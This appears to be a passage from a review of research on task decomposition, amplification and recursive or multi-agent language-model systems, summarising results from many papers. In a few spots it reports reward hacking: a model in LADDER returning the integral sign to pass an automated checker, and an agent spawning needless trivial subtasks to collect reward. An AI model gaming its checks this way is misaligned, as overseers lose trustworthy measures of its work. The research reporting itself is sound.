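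Here $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is the share of the ideal score that remains after the split with the best possible workers and combining step, $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is the share that the actual combining step preserves, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the share that remains after the workers' mistakes. If these are 95%, 95% and 90%, the system gets about 81% of the ideal score, so a model that reads everything at once has to score above 81% to do better. The lost clue in a mystery lowers $\rho_{\text{task}}$, and better workers can't recover it.

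Xu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on texts of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the text usually matched or beat reading it all at once for summarising, answering questions about a text and finding numbers in a long list. It failed at identifying a character from dialogue, where the evidence was spread across the pieces. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens made little difference overall.

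The wording of the subtasks also mattered. Instructions that accounted for how the answers would be combined worked noticeably better than ones that just passed the original task down. For example, suppose a list is split among several workers to find its second-smallest number. Each worker has to report the two smallest numbers in its piece, because the two smallest in the whole list might be in the same piece. If a worker reports only the second-smallest, the right answer can be impossible to recover.

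Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a remedy for mistakes that spread upwards. Alongside the summaries, they passed up sentences from the book itself, so that the model could check one against the other. Their results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters show how much each ingredient contributes:

| What the model works from | Agreement with an expert's summary, 194 books | Correct claims, one book checked by hand |
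|---|---|---|
| The whole text at once | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Summaries of summaries | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries with sentences from the book | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Sentences from the book alone | 23.5 | 48.8% |

The first column of scores combines how many of the summary's facts appear in the expert's version with how many of the expert's facts the summary includes. Source sentences alone did badly because they tended to focus on dialogue and minor scenes. The comparison is a little unfair to reading everything at once, because the model could take in only 128,000 tokens and the books averaged 133,000, so it never saw the end of some of them. This limit doesn't affect the improvement from adding source sentences, which supports the earlier idea of letting labellers look at the original text.

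Training on whole books has also become possible, though in 2021 the OpenAI team thought it was probably infeasible with simple methods. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (Saxena, Tang and Keller, 2025) describes a way to do it with much less memory. The resulting 406-million-parameter model nearly matched OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model on BookSum, scoring 42.8 against 43.2 on a measure of shared words.

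It also reads a book in short pieces, but it passes on lists of numbers instead of written summaries, and training adjusts the reading and the writing together. An error in the final summary can therefore change how the model reads chapter 2, which was impossible in OpenAI's setup. But people can't read the lists of numbers. The method also needs finished summaries of whole books to learn from, while amplification is meant to work without them.

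*NexusSum* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents summarise a book in pieces and then compress the result. The system scored 30% higher than Saxena's model on BookSum, using a measure of similarity in meaning.

Reading a whole book at once still has weaknesses. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics and compared the results with summaries that the models wrote from memory. Having the text usually helped, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the summaries from memory were often better, so the models were evidently not making good use of the text. Fu and colleagues didn't test splitting the books, and the models in all these comparisons are well behind those of late 2026. Since the outcome depends on how well a model handles long texts, reading the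 book whole may already compare more favourably with splitting than it did in these tests.

Even with a model that read books perfectly, the reason for the 2021 experiment would remain, because a person would still need over 12 hours to check the model's summary. Checking is also hard to divide into smaller tasks. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models find errors in summaries of novels, and it was designed so that finding an error requires comparing distant chapters rather than looking up a single fact. A labeller who sees only a few passages could miss such an error, just as the model missed the meaning of "hand".

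### The distillation that OpenAI left out

Wu and colleagues never trained a model to go straight from a book to its final summary. Amplification would include this step, but it needed a much longer context than GPT-3 had. It would also have saved little, because reading the leaves takes most of the computation. Their finished system still had to run the whole tree to summarise a new book.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta later did something close to the missing step. An earlier version of Llama 3 summarised pieces of long documents and then summarised the summaries, and Meta trained the new model to produce a summary from the full document. *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses a similar method, in which models with short contexts split and summarise long documents to write questions and answers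 for training models with longer contexts.

Like amplification, both projects split up a task to produce training data for a model that then does the task without splitting it. Their aim was to make models better at handling long texts. A test of amplification would also give the new model to labellers as a helper and measure whether their judgments improved. For instance, the model could answer labellers' questions about each novel while they judged a comparison of ten novels.

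## Reinforcement learning: agents that delegate to copies of themselves

A program decided in advance how OpenAI's model would split each book. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to choose their own splits. Each model works as a recursive agent, which can hand a subtask to a new copy of itself, wait for the answer and continue. The copy can delegate too, so a task may grow into a tree of agents.

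Training recursive agents is a lot like amplification. The same model works at every node, so practice on a small subtask can improve its work on a large one. The subtasks also tend to be easier than the tasks they come from, which gives the model practice problems at many levels of difficulty without anyone writing them.

However, the reward usually comes from outside, such as from a program that checks whether the task is done, whereas amplification relies only on H's judgments. A recursive agent also still has to run the tree for every new task after training, unlike a model trained by amplification.

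### A reward for every agent in the tree

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents to delegate through several levels. According to their survey, earlier systems that learned to delegate by reinforcement learning used only one level of sub-agents. In one of these, Kimi K2.5, only the top agent was trained, while a fixed older version did the subtasks.

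Their agent works by writing short Python programs. One function it can call launches a copy of the agent with a goal the parent has written, and returns the copy's answer. The parent can launch several copies at once, or wait for one answer before writing the next goal. The researchers limit the depth of the tree of copies and the number of steps each copy can take, and the agent decides everything else.

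If only the success of the whole task counted, a copy that did its part well would get nothing when another copy failed. Gandhi and colleagues therefore reward each agent for its own task. If $s(X)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for success on task $X$, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks that the agent handed out, its reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

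The second term is a bonus for delegating tasks that the children complete, and it is zero if the agent didn't delegate. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that solves its own task while two of its three children succeed gets a reward of about 1.27. The researchers used this bonus only for long documents. They set $\lambda$ to zero in their other tests because the untrained model already delegated often enough to learn from.

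The bonus depends on the children's success rate because rewarding the number of successful children led the agent to launch more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. When the researchers tried that reward, the agent's success on the actual tasks collapsed after about 40 training steps.

The method runs eight separate trees for the same task. To judge whether an agent's reward is good or bad, it subtracts the average reward of the top agents in the other seven trees. If those seven top agents all failed, a child that solved its subtask gets full credit, so the model can learn from parts of a task that it can't yet do as a whole.

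Deep trees create another problem, because they contain far more small subtasks than large ones. Let $N_d$ be the number of agents at depth $d$ in a batch, $N$ the total, and $D$ the greatest depth. Each agent at depth $d$ gets the weight

$$w_d = \frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}$$

If a batch has one agent at the top, 10 below it and 100 below those, the bottom level would supply 90% of the training signal without weighting. Weighting reduces that to a third, the same share as each of the other two levels. The 2018 puzzle experiments balanced their levels in much the same way.

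Both the separate rewards and the weighting improved performance. On crafting tasks, the full method succeeded 89% of the time. Success fell to 75% without the weighting, to 79% when every agent received the top agent's reward, and to 61% with both changes. Rewarding children for their own subtasks raised the success rate, which is indirect evidence that better work at the lower levels helps the level above.

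### Tests on crafting, long transcripts and web research

The crafting tasks imitate the game Minecraft, in which making a beehive requires planks, and making planks requires logs. The researchers invented new items and recipes so they could make these chains of recipes as long as they liked. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on items with a crafting depth of 4 to 6, and tested it on depths of 2 to 9. They also trained a single agent that had to do everything itself.

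In the long-document test, a 30-billion-parameter model answered questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games that were at least 55,000 tokens long, though it could hold only 32,000 tokens at once during training. In the third test, the agents answered questions that required a chain of web searches, such as identifying a historical ruler, then a legend about him, then the year of a film about the legend. Neither test had a program to check subtasks, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged them.

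| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all depths, 8,000 tokens of context | 24% | 95% |
| Crafting, depth 7 to 9, 8,000 tokens | 0% | 88% |
| Crafting, all depths, ample context | 73% | 96% |
| Crafting, depth 7 to 9, ample context | 20% | 88% |
| Long transcripts (average score out of 1) | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| Web research, 50 questions | 24% | 40% |

The crafting results are the strongest. The single agent solved only 20% of the hardest problems, even with enough context for the whole task. Given 25 attempts at each problem, it solved 48% at least once. The recursive agent solved 88% with about half as many steps. It also delegated beyond the six-level limit used in training.

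The other two comparisons are less clear. The single agent could not read a whole transcript during training, so it learned to search for keywords. It kept doing this in the test, even though its context could then hold the whole transcript. Its low score therefore partly reflects the training limit. In web research, the difference is eight questions out of 50, or 16 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 18 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

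Delegation saves time only when subtasks can run in parallel. On the hardest crafting problems that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 73 seconds and the single agent took 180. In web research, where each search depended on the one before it, the recursive agent took 18 times as long as the single agent and used 28 times as many tokens. On a simpler task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

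Crafting also makes splitting unusually easy. The agent can look up a recipe, and each ingredient it lacks is a ready-made subtask. The instructions strongly recommended delegating the ingredients, so the agent had to learn to carry out a split and keep track of the results, but didn't need to discover what the parts were. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the subtasks in their experiments mostly resembled smaller versions of the parent task, whereas real projects often call for different kinds of work, such as debugging or checking sources. They trained a separate agent for each test, so they don't know whether skill at delegating web searches would help with other tasks.

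### Credit for good splits

An agent can delegate subtasks that its children solve but that don't help with its own task. Under the formula above, with $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that fails its own task but delegates one trivial subtask still gets a reward of 0.4. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that a reward for solved subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to create.

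Their method, SERA, has separate rewards for splitting a task, solving the parts and judging the results. When a parent delegates a subtask, it first writes a short list of criteria for success, each with a weight. It can't change them after seeing the child's work. Another call to the same model then gives the work a score

$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $g$ is 1 if the child finished the subtask and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion, and $c_j$ is how well the work meets it, from 0 to 1. For example, a parent that asks for the cost of a transit design might give a weight of 0.5 to including maintenance, 0.3 to using current prices and 0.2 to stating a margin of error. A child that does the first two fully but leaves out the margin of error scores 0.8.

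The same model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it, so a naive training method could teach it to write easy criteria and give its own work high scores. Lyu and colleagues instead train the criteria against outcomes that the model doesn't control. They run the same subtask several times from the same starting point and have a program or an outside judge mark each attempt as a success or failure. The more reliably the criteria rank successes above failures, the higher the reward for them. The outside judge has no other role in training, which in one test reduced the number of calls to it from about 148,000 to 36,000.

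These criteria can show that a child did what its parent asked, but not that the parent asked for the right thing. SERA uses a separate reward for the parent's requests. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation receives a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves that lie below it. For example, a delegation with six of the tree's eight leaves below it receives 0.75. If the task fails, every delegation receives zero.

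This is a crude measure of how good a split is. It shows how much of the work in a successful tree passed through a delegation, but not whether a different split would have been better. A parent that passes its entire task to one child, which then divides it sensibly, gets full credit for a pointless step. The measure also weights all leaves equally, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared SERA with Recursive Agent Optimization on the crafting tasks and on TextWorld-Sync, using the same 4-billion-parameter model for both methods. TextWorld-Sync consists of text-based tasks in which agents share an environment and have to coordinate, for instance because they need the same resource.

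| Training method | Crafting | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| The same, with the reward for splits | 68.9% | 51.3% |
| Criteria without training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Criteria with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| SERA (trained criteria and the reward for splits) | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to write good criteria. On the crafting tasks, the criteria the small model learned to write led to better results than those that Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks also makes the model better at solving them.

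The reward for splits helped only on TextWorld-Sync, and only in combination with the criteria, plausibly because crafting recipes already provide the split, while a bad division of work in a shared environment creates conflicts. The gain on TextWorld-Sync was largest on the hardest tasks, where success rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. The evidence is still thin, since both tests are synthetic and results for the full method varied by about 3.5 points between three training runs, compared with an average gain of 4.8 points.

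### Recursive language models

The systems described so far learned to delegate through training. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) mainly studies what existing models can do when given a better way to delegate. In a recursive language model, the software stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text and to call itself on them.

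Because the calls are part of a program, a two-line loop can send 1,000 pieces of text to 1,000 copies. An agent that had to write out each request would soon run out of space. The program also stores the copies' answers in variables, so the main model doesn't have to read them all, and the final answer can be longer than the model could write in one go.

On a test in which the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. As a recursive language model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, it scored 58. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many levels of calls the model could use:

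| Model and test | No calls | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about program code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about program code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

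Deeper recursion sometimes helped a lot and sometimes made results worse. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its programs, and with deeper recursion the copies made them too. On questions about code, it did best without calling copies of itself. Some tests were small, with only 20 questions about pairs of entries, so differences of a few points mean little.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of many connected steps. It solved 38.7% of them working alone, 50.6% as a recursive language model that chose how to divide the problems, and 65.6% when it was also given instructions on how to divide them. In mathematics, it solved 26.0% working alone, but only 5.6% when it chose how to divide the work and 32.0% with the instructions. The model could evidently solve many of the parts but often failed to identify them by itself.

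Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively also raised its scores on four unrelated tests by a median of 28%. The training covered only the main model's job of writing programs and launching calls. The researchers assumed that answering a call takes roughly the same skills as ordinary reasoning, which the model already had.

### Why isolated subtasks may be easier to learn from

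Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that showing a model only one piece of a problem can have an advantage, as well as the drawbacks that worry critics of amplification. It stops the model from learning to rely on clues that have nothing to do with its subtask. Three of the four researchers had earlier proved that recursion lets a model carry out much longer computations within the same context.

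An ordinary model and a recursive model learn from the same worked examples, but the ordinary model reads everything written so far, including finished subtasks, while the recursive model reads only the subtask it is working on. The recursive model delegates subtasks to fresh copies of itself, and each copy returns only its answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, one copy computes double(2) and returns 4, another computes square(4) and returns 6, and the parent adds 1 to get 7.

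On problems like those in training, the theory predicts little difference. Yang and colleagues prove that the ordinary model can imitate the recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in size, so it should need at most a constant factor more examples. On other problems the difference can be large. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the part of a sequence $x$ that belongs to the current subtask. If a model reads only $\Pi(x)$ and gives correct answers on all its training sequences, then it also answers correctly on any new sequence $x'$ for which

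$$\Pi(x') = \Pi(x) \text{ for some training sequence } x$$

The model doesn't receive the rest of $x'$ as input, so that part can't affect its output, however unfamiliar it is. The ordinary model receives the whole sequence and can learn a rule that depends on other parts of it. Suppose that in every training example, some earlier subtask returns the same number as the final answer. Copying that number is a simpler rule than doing the calculation, and it fits the examples perfectly. For this case, a second theorem states that if a rule that uses the whole sequence is simpler than every rule that uses only the subtask, then the ordinary model gets some subtask right inside a training sequence but wrong when it stands alone.

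The experiments fit the theory well. The researchers trained small transformers on worked examples of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. At one and a half to two times that length, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the ordinary model 14.2%. Beyond five times that length, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%. They also planted six misleading clues in the training examples and removed them from the test. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive model's stayed above 85%. Most of the ordinary model's wrong answers were the ones the clues suggested.

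The guarantee does not cover subtasks the model has never seen. The recursive model therefore did worse on the longest problems, where some subtasks were longer than any in training. The examples also came with correct splits, so neither model had to find one. For amplification, the result supports giving each copy of X only its own subquestion, provided that the subquestion contains everything the answer depends on. For example, a judge who sees only a misleading quotation from a film review can still be misled by it.

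### Transfer to longer and different tasks

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) looked for the same effect in larger models. Their idea is that a task can be new as a whole while every call to the model looks familiar. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to work recursively on short tasks, again training only the main model's part, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores in training. The same model without recursion often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

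The skill also carried over to new subjects when the same approach worked. For example, a model that learned to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems. In both cases the program ranks candidates by having copies judge them, and only the judging requires knowledge of style or mathematics.

Transfer was much weaker when the tasks needed different approaches. On eight hard tests unlike those in training, the 30-billion-parameter model's average rose from 15.3 to 22.3, which was no better than the 22.6 it scored by reading the text without recursion. A stronger 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. The 30-billion-parameter model also learned to delegate less, using copies on 36% of tasks instead of 50%. Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to split tasks if it can find other ways to raise its score.

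The researchers got better results by supplying a way to divide the tasks. For each of the eight tests, they had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples, work out a program for dividing such tasks, and invent easier tasks on which the same program would work. In some of the easier tasks, the software returned prepared correct answers in place of real calls. The researchers then fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 examples of the main model's part in this work, along with a smaller set for the copies. The fine-tuned model averaged 58.5, delegated on 97% of tasks and used about half as many tokens.

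This division of labour is close to the one in amplification, where H supplies the splits for a model to learn. It also shows that a model can learn how to split tasks separately from how to solve the parts. But the trained skills came from splits tailored to each family of tests, so they provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody has found a good split.

### Easier variants instead of parts

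Some methods with similar names don't split tasks. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) trains a model on easier variants of a problem, which the paper describes as recursive problem decomposition. The model only practises on these variants, and their answers aren't used to solve the original problem. In contrast, if you split the integral of $x^2 + \cos x$ into two integrals, you add their answers to solve the original.

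The method starts with a problem that the model can't solve and asks the model for easier versions, then for easier versions of those. One of the published examples is

$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int \frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int \frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

The first integral simplifies to the third because its denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$. The second, supposedly easier than the first, is much harder than either. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the model often misjudged difficulty, and about 8% of the variants in one experiment were effectively unsolvable. These did little harm, since the model got no reward for them and so learned nothing from them.

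The model produced about 5,000 variants of ten problems. Reinforcement learning on these variants raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on 100 other undergraduate integrals from 1% to 82%. When it trained on only the ten original problems, accuracy never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero, because a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. The easier variants were essential, as the easy levels were in the theoretical work on composing permutations.

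LADDER depends on an outside program to check the model's answer against a numerical estimate of the integral at five random places. Early on, the model exploited this check by returning the integral sign as its answer, so the researchers had to add filters. No such check exists for tasks like comparing transit designs, so a model could practise on a thousand simpler comparisons without learning which answers were right.

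In *Ladders of Thought*, Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026) take an approach between variants and parts. They replace some of a question's facts with a conclusion that follows from them, which leaves less to work out but keeps the question and its answer the same. This method needs a worked solution and produces training examples rather than helpers.

### One trained level as a helper for the next

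Most of these results don't directly test whether a model that has mastered one level can help train the next. Recursive Agent Optimization and SERA train all levels at once. When their agents solve deeper problems than they saw in training, this shows they can apply the same skill more times, though this requires running a bigger tree. To test amplification's claim, the researchers would have to train the model to answer without delegating and then use it as a helper on larger tasks.

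In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out something close to one round of this. Their model split requests that required several software tools, such as looking up a booking and then changing it, and solved each part separately. They joined the parts into one continuous solution and trained the same model to produce it from the original request. After further reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on conversations with several requests rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. A version trained only with reinforcement learning, using a similar reward, scored 26.8%.

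This is evidence that a model can learn from its own combined answers on fairly realistic tasks. But the model saw a correct solution while choosing the split, and the researchers discarded any result that didn't match that solution. They also stopped after one round, so the improved model never helped with harder requests. Its answers still spell out the split step by step, so the distillation was only partial.

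LADDER includes a small test of whether an earlier round of training matters for a later one. The earlier round raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50% to 73% on a qualifying exam for MIT's integration contest. For each question the model still got wrong, Simonds and Yoshiyama generated about 800 variants and trained the model on them for up to 100 steps, which brought the score to 90%. They counted a question as solved if the model got it right at any point during this practice. When they started from the original model instead, the same practice solved none of those questions. The later round therefore built on the earlier one, but used the earlier model only as a starting point, not as a helper.

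The closest test comes from the November 2026 work on transfer. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that their trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time and the original model solved 57.7% of the time. They chained the tasks in groups of four, giving the agent two attempts at each task and revealing the next only after it solved the current one. Working alone in one growing context, the trained model completed 55.2% of the chains.

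The researchers then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy, and it completed 77.5%. Telling it to delegate this way without the extra training lowered its score to 47.2%. The same extra training lowered the original model's score from 19.3% to 9.9%. Delegating whole tasks to copies therefore helped only when the copies had already learned to do them, as amplification requires at each new level.

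Even so, the trained model completed fewer chains than its success rate on single tasks would predict. At 97.5% per task, independent successes would complete about 90% of the four-task chains without any second attempts. The chains are also a weak form of composition, because the tasks were unrelated and no answer had to combine the others. After each task, the software also showed the agent whether its answer was right, so no error could pass unnoticed from one copy to the next.

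## Splitting work without further training: controlled tests and large projects

Capable models can also divide work without being trained to delegate. A developer writes the instructions and a program that passes messages between copies of the model. This system carries out half of a round of amplification, so developers can use it to test whether several copies working together outperform a single copy, as amplification requires.

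### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and failed completely with more.

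Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each one. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model replied with its move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. This split hides complexity in Harth's sense almost perfectly, because a position fits on one line and later calls need no history beyond the previous move.

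For each move, the system collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single call is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance of getting all $s$ moves right is then

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

Without voting, a run of a million moves with an error rate of one in 1,000 would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

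Voting this way depends on small steps. If each worker had to make 1,000 moves with a 1% chance of error on each, almost every reply would contain a mistake, and reaching the same reliability would take roughly 20,000 times as much computation.

With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. But the errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the software discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If that mistake had been its most common answer, more votes would have made the system more likely to choose the wrong move.

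Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike. Adding people might also help, because in the safety tasks Shi and colleagues studied, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a long plan, and deliberately did not test whether models can come up with one. A later theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), cites the result as an example of how checking each small step can stop errors from building up. Its theory doesn't cover open-ended debate between models, where a message can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

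In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used the model to choose the splits as well. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, and other copies voted on the proposals. The process could repeat through five levels. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above the accuracy of a single call. The model did H's job at every level, but its training data presumably included many explanations of how to divide up a multiplication.

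### Financial analysis and crafting recipes

Most work doesn't come with a known sequence of tiny steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning. In one type of team, a coordinator handed out subtasks and checked the results, much as H does. In another, the agents worked separately and the software simply joined their answers together. The table gives average success rates:

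| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in a game | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The finance tasks divided naturally into independent searches. One agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material.

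On the crafting tasks, the teams divided the work when there was little need to. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used much of the budget on messages to each other.

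The teams' failure is better evidence against dividing this work by role than against dividing it at all. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents did far better than single agents on similar crafting tasks. Unlike the teams, those agents had been trained to delegate, and they delegated whole ingredients, which took real work to make.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust result, but their statistics don't fully support that description. The effect that would show teams losing their advantage does not pass their strictest test, because the study has only six kinds of task. That test supports only the expected finding that systems score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. The threshold did predict the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks,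 though each type of team attempted only 20 tasks per case.

One of their additional tests, which is closer to amplification, mixed strong and weak models in teams with a coordinator to do web research. With all three companies' models, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. With Claude models, the team with a weak coordinator and strong workers also beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%, but with the other companies' models it did worse than the all-strong team. H will also have to direct copies of X that know more than H does, so it is encouraging that weaker coordinators could make good use of stronger workers.

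Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, while teams with both a coordinator and direct contact between workers took 44. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in tests on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. Amplification avoids some of this coordination because copies of X communicate only with H. But if H gives a copy too little information, it can't ask another copy for the rest.

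### What each worker gets to see

*AgentWeave* (2026), which describes software for running agents efficiently, has a simple example of workers getting too little information. The first sentence of a quiz question states that the film *We're No Angels* is about three escaped convicts. The second names the actors who played two of them and asks who played the third. If each sentence goes to a different worker, one has no question to answer and the other doesn't know which film the question is about.

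Isolating workers can also help. An early reason for trying it was to make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model actually reaches its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods: a model reasoned step by step, wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text, or had separate copies answer the subquestions without seeing the rest. The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or added misleading hints to the question. With separate copies, the final answer depended more on the written reasoning and less on the hints, but accuracy was somewhat lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For amplification, this makes the tree a better record of where a training answer came from, although each copy may still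 give misleading reasons for its own small answer.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, used a similar contrast to study accuracy. In one design, a single agent worked through a planner's list of subtasks and could see everything it had done so far. In the other, separate workers did the same subtasks and each passed only a short message to the next. The difference between them shows what isolation adds once the split is fixed. The table gives the isolated workers' advantage, in points out of 100, for models in order of increasing capability:

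| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collecting facts from many searches | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans: common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office tasks | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans: requirements for the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

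In the household game, one worker finds an object and the next does something with it, so the message only has to say where the object is. In the office tasks, later steps depend on exact details such as identification numbers and times, which a short message easily loses. Yu and colleagues summarise the advantage of isolation as

$$G = R - \beta L$$

where $R$ is how much earlier detail the message leaves out, $L$ is how much of the information the next worker needed is lost, and $\beta$ is larger for more capable models. A weak model benefits when the message removes clutter. A strong model can ignore the clutter, so it gains little and notices the missing information more. The researchers never measured $\beta$ directly, but removing needed details from the messages lowered scores in every case they reported.

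Splitting a task often lowered success when the workers were not isolated. In the household game, following the list of subtasks in one shared context reduced success for all three models, by 19 points for the strongest. With isolated workers, the weakest model's success rose from 36.6% working alone to 54.5%, while the strongest model's barely changed, from 90.3% to 89.5%. If this pattern continues, X will gain less from splitting a given task as it improves, and H will need to find harder tasks on which copies of X still help.

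In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation. They tested models on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving a single agent and a team the same number of reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a team working step by step 37.6%, and a team working on parallel subtasks 34.2%. On one set of questions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher as a step-by-step team (66%) than as a single agent (60%). But the single agent tended to stop reasoning well before its limit, so the team's several calls could produce more reasoning under the same nominal budget.

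They also argue theoretically that an ideal reader of the full context can always do at least as well as a reader of a message between workers, because the message contains only information from its writer's context. This holds only if the full context fits into one model and the model uses it perfectly, which real models don't.

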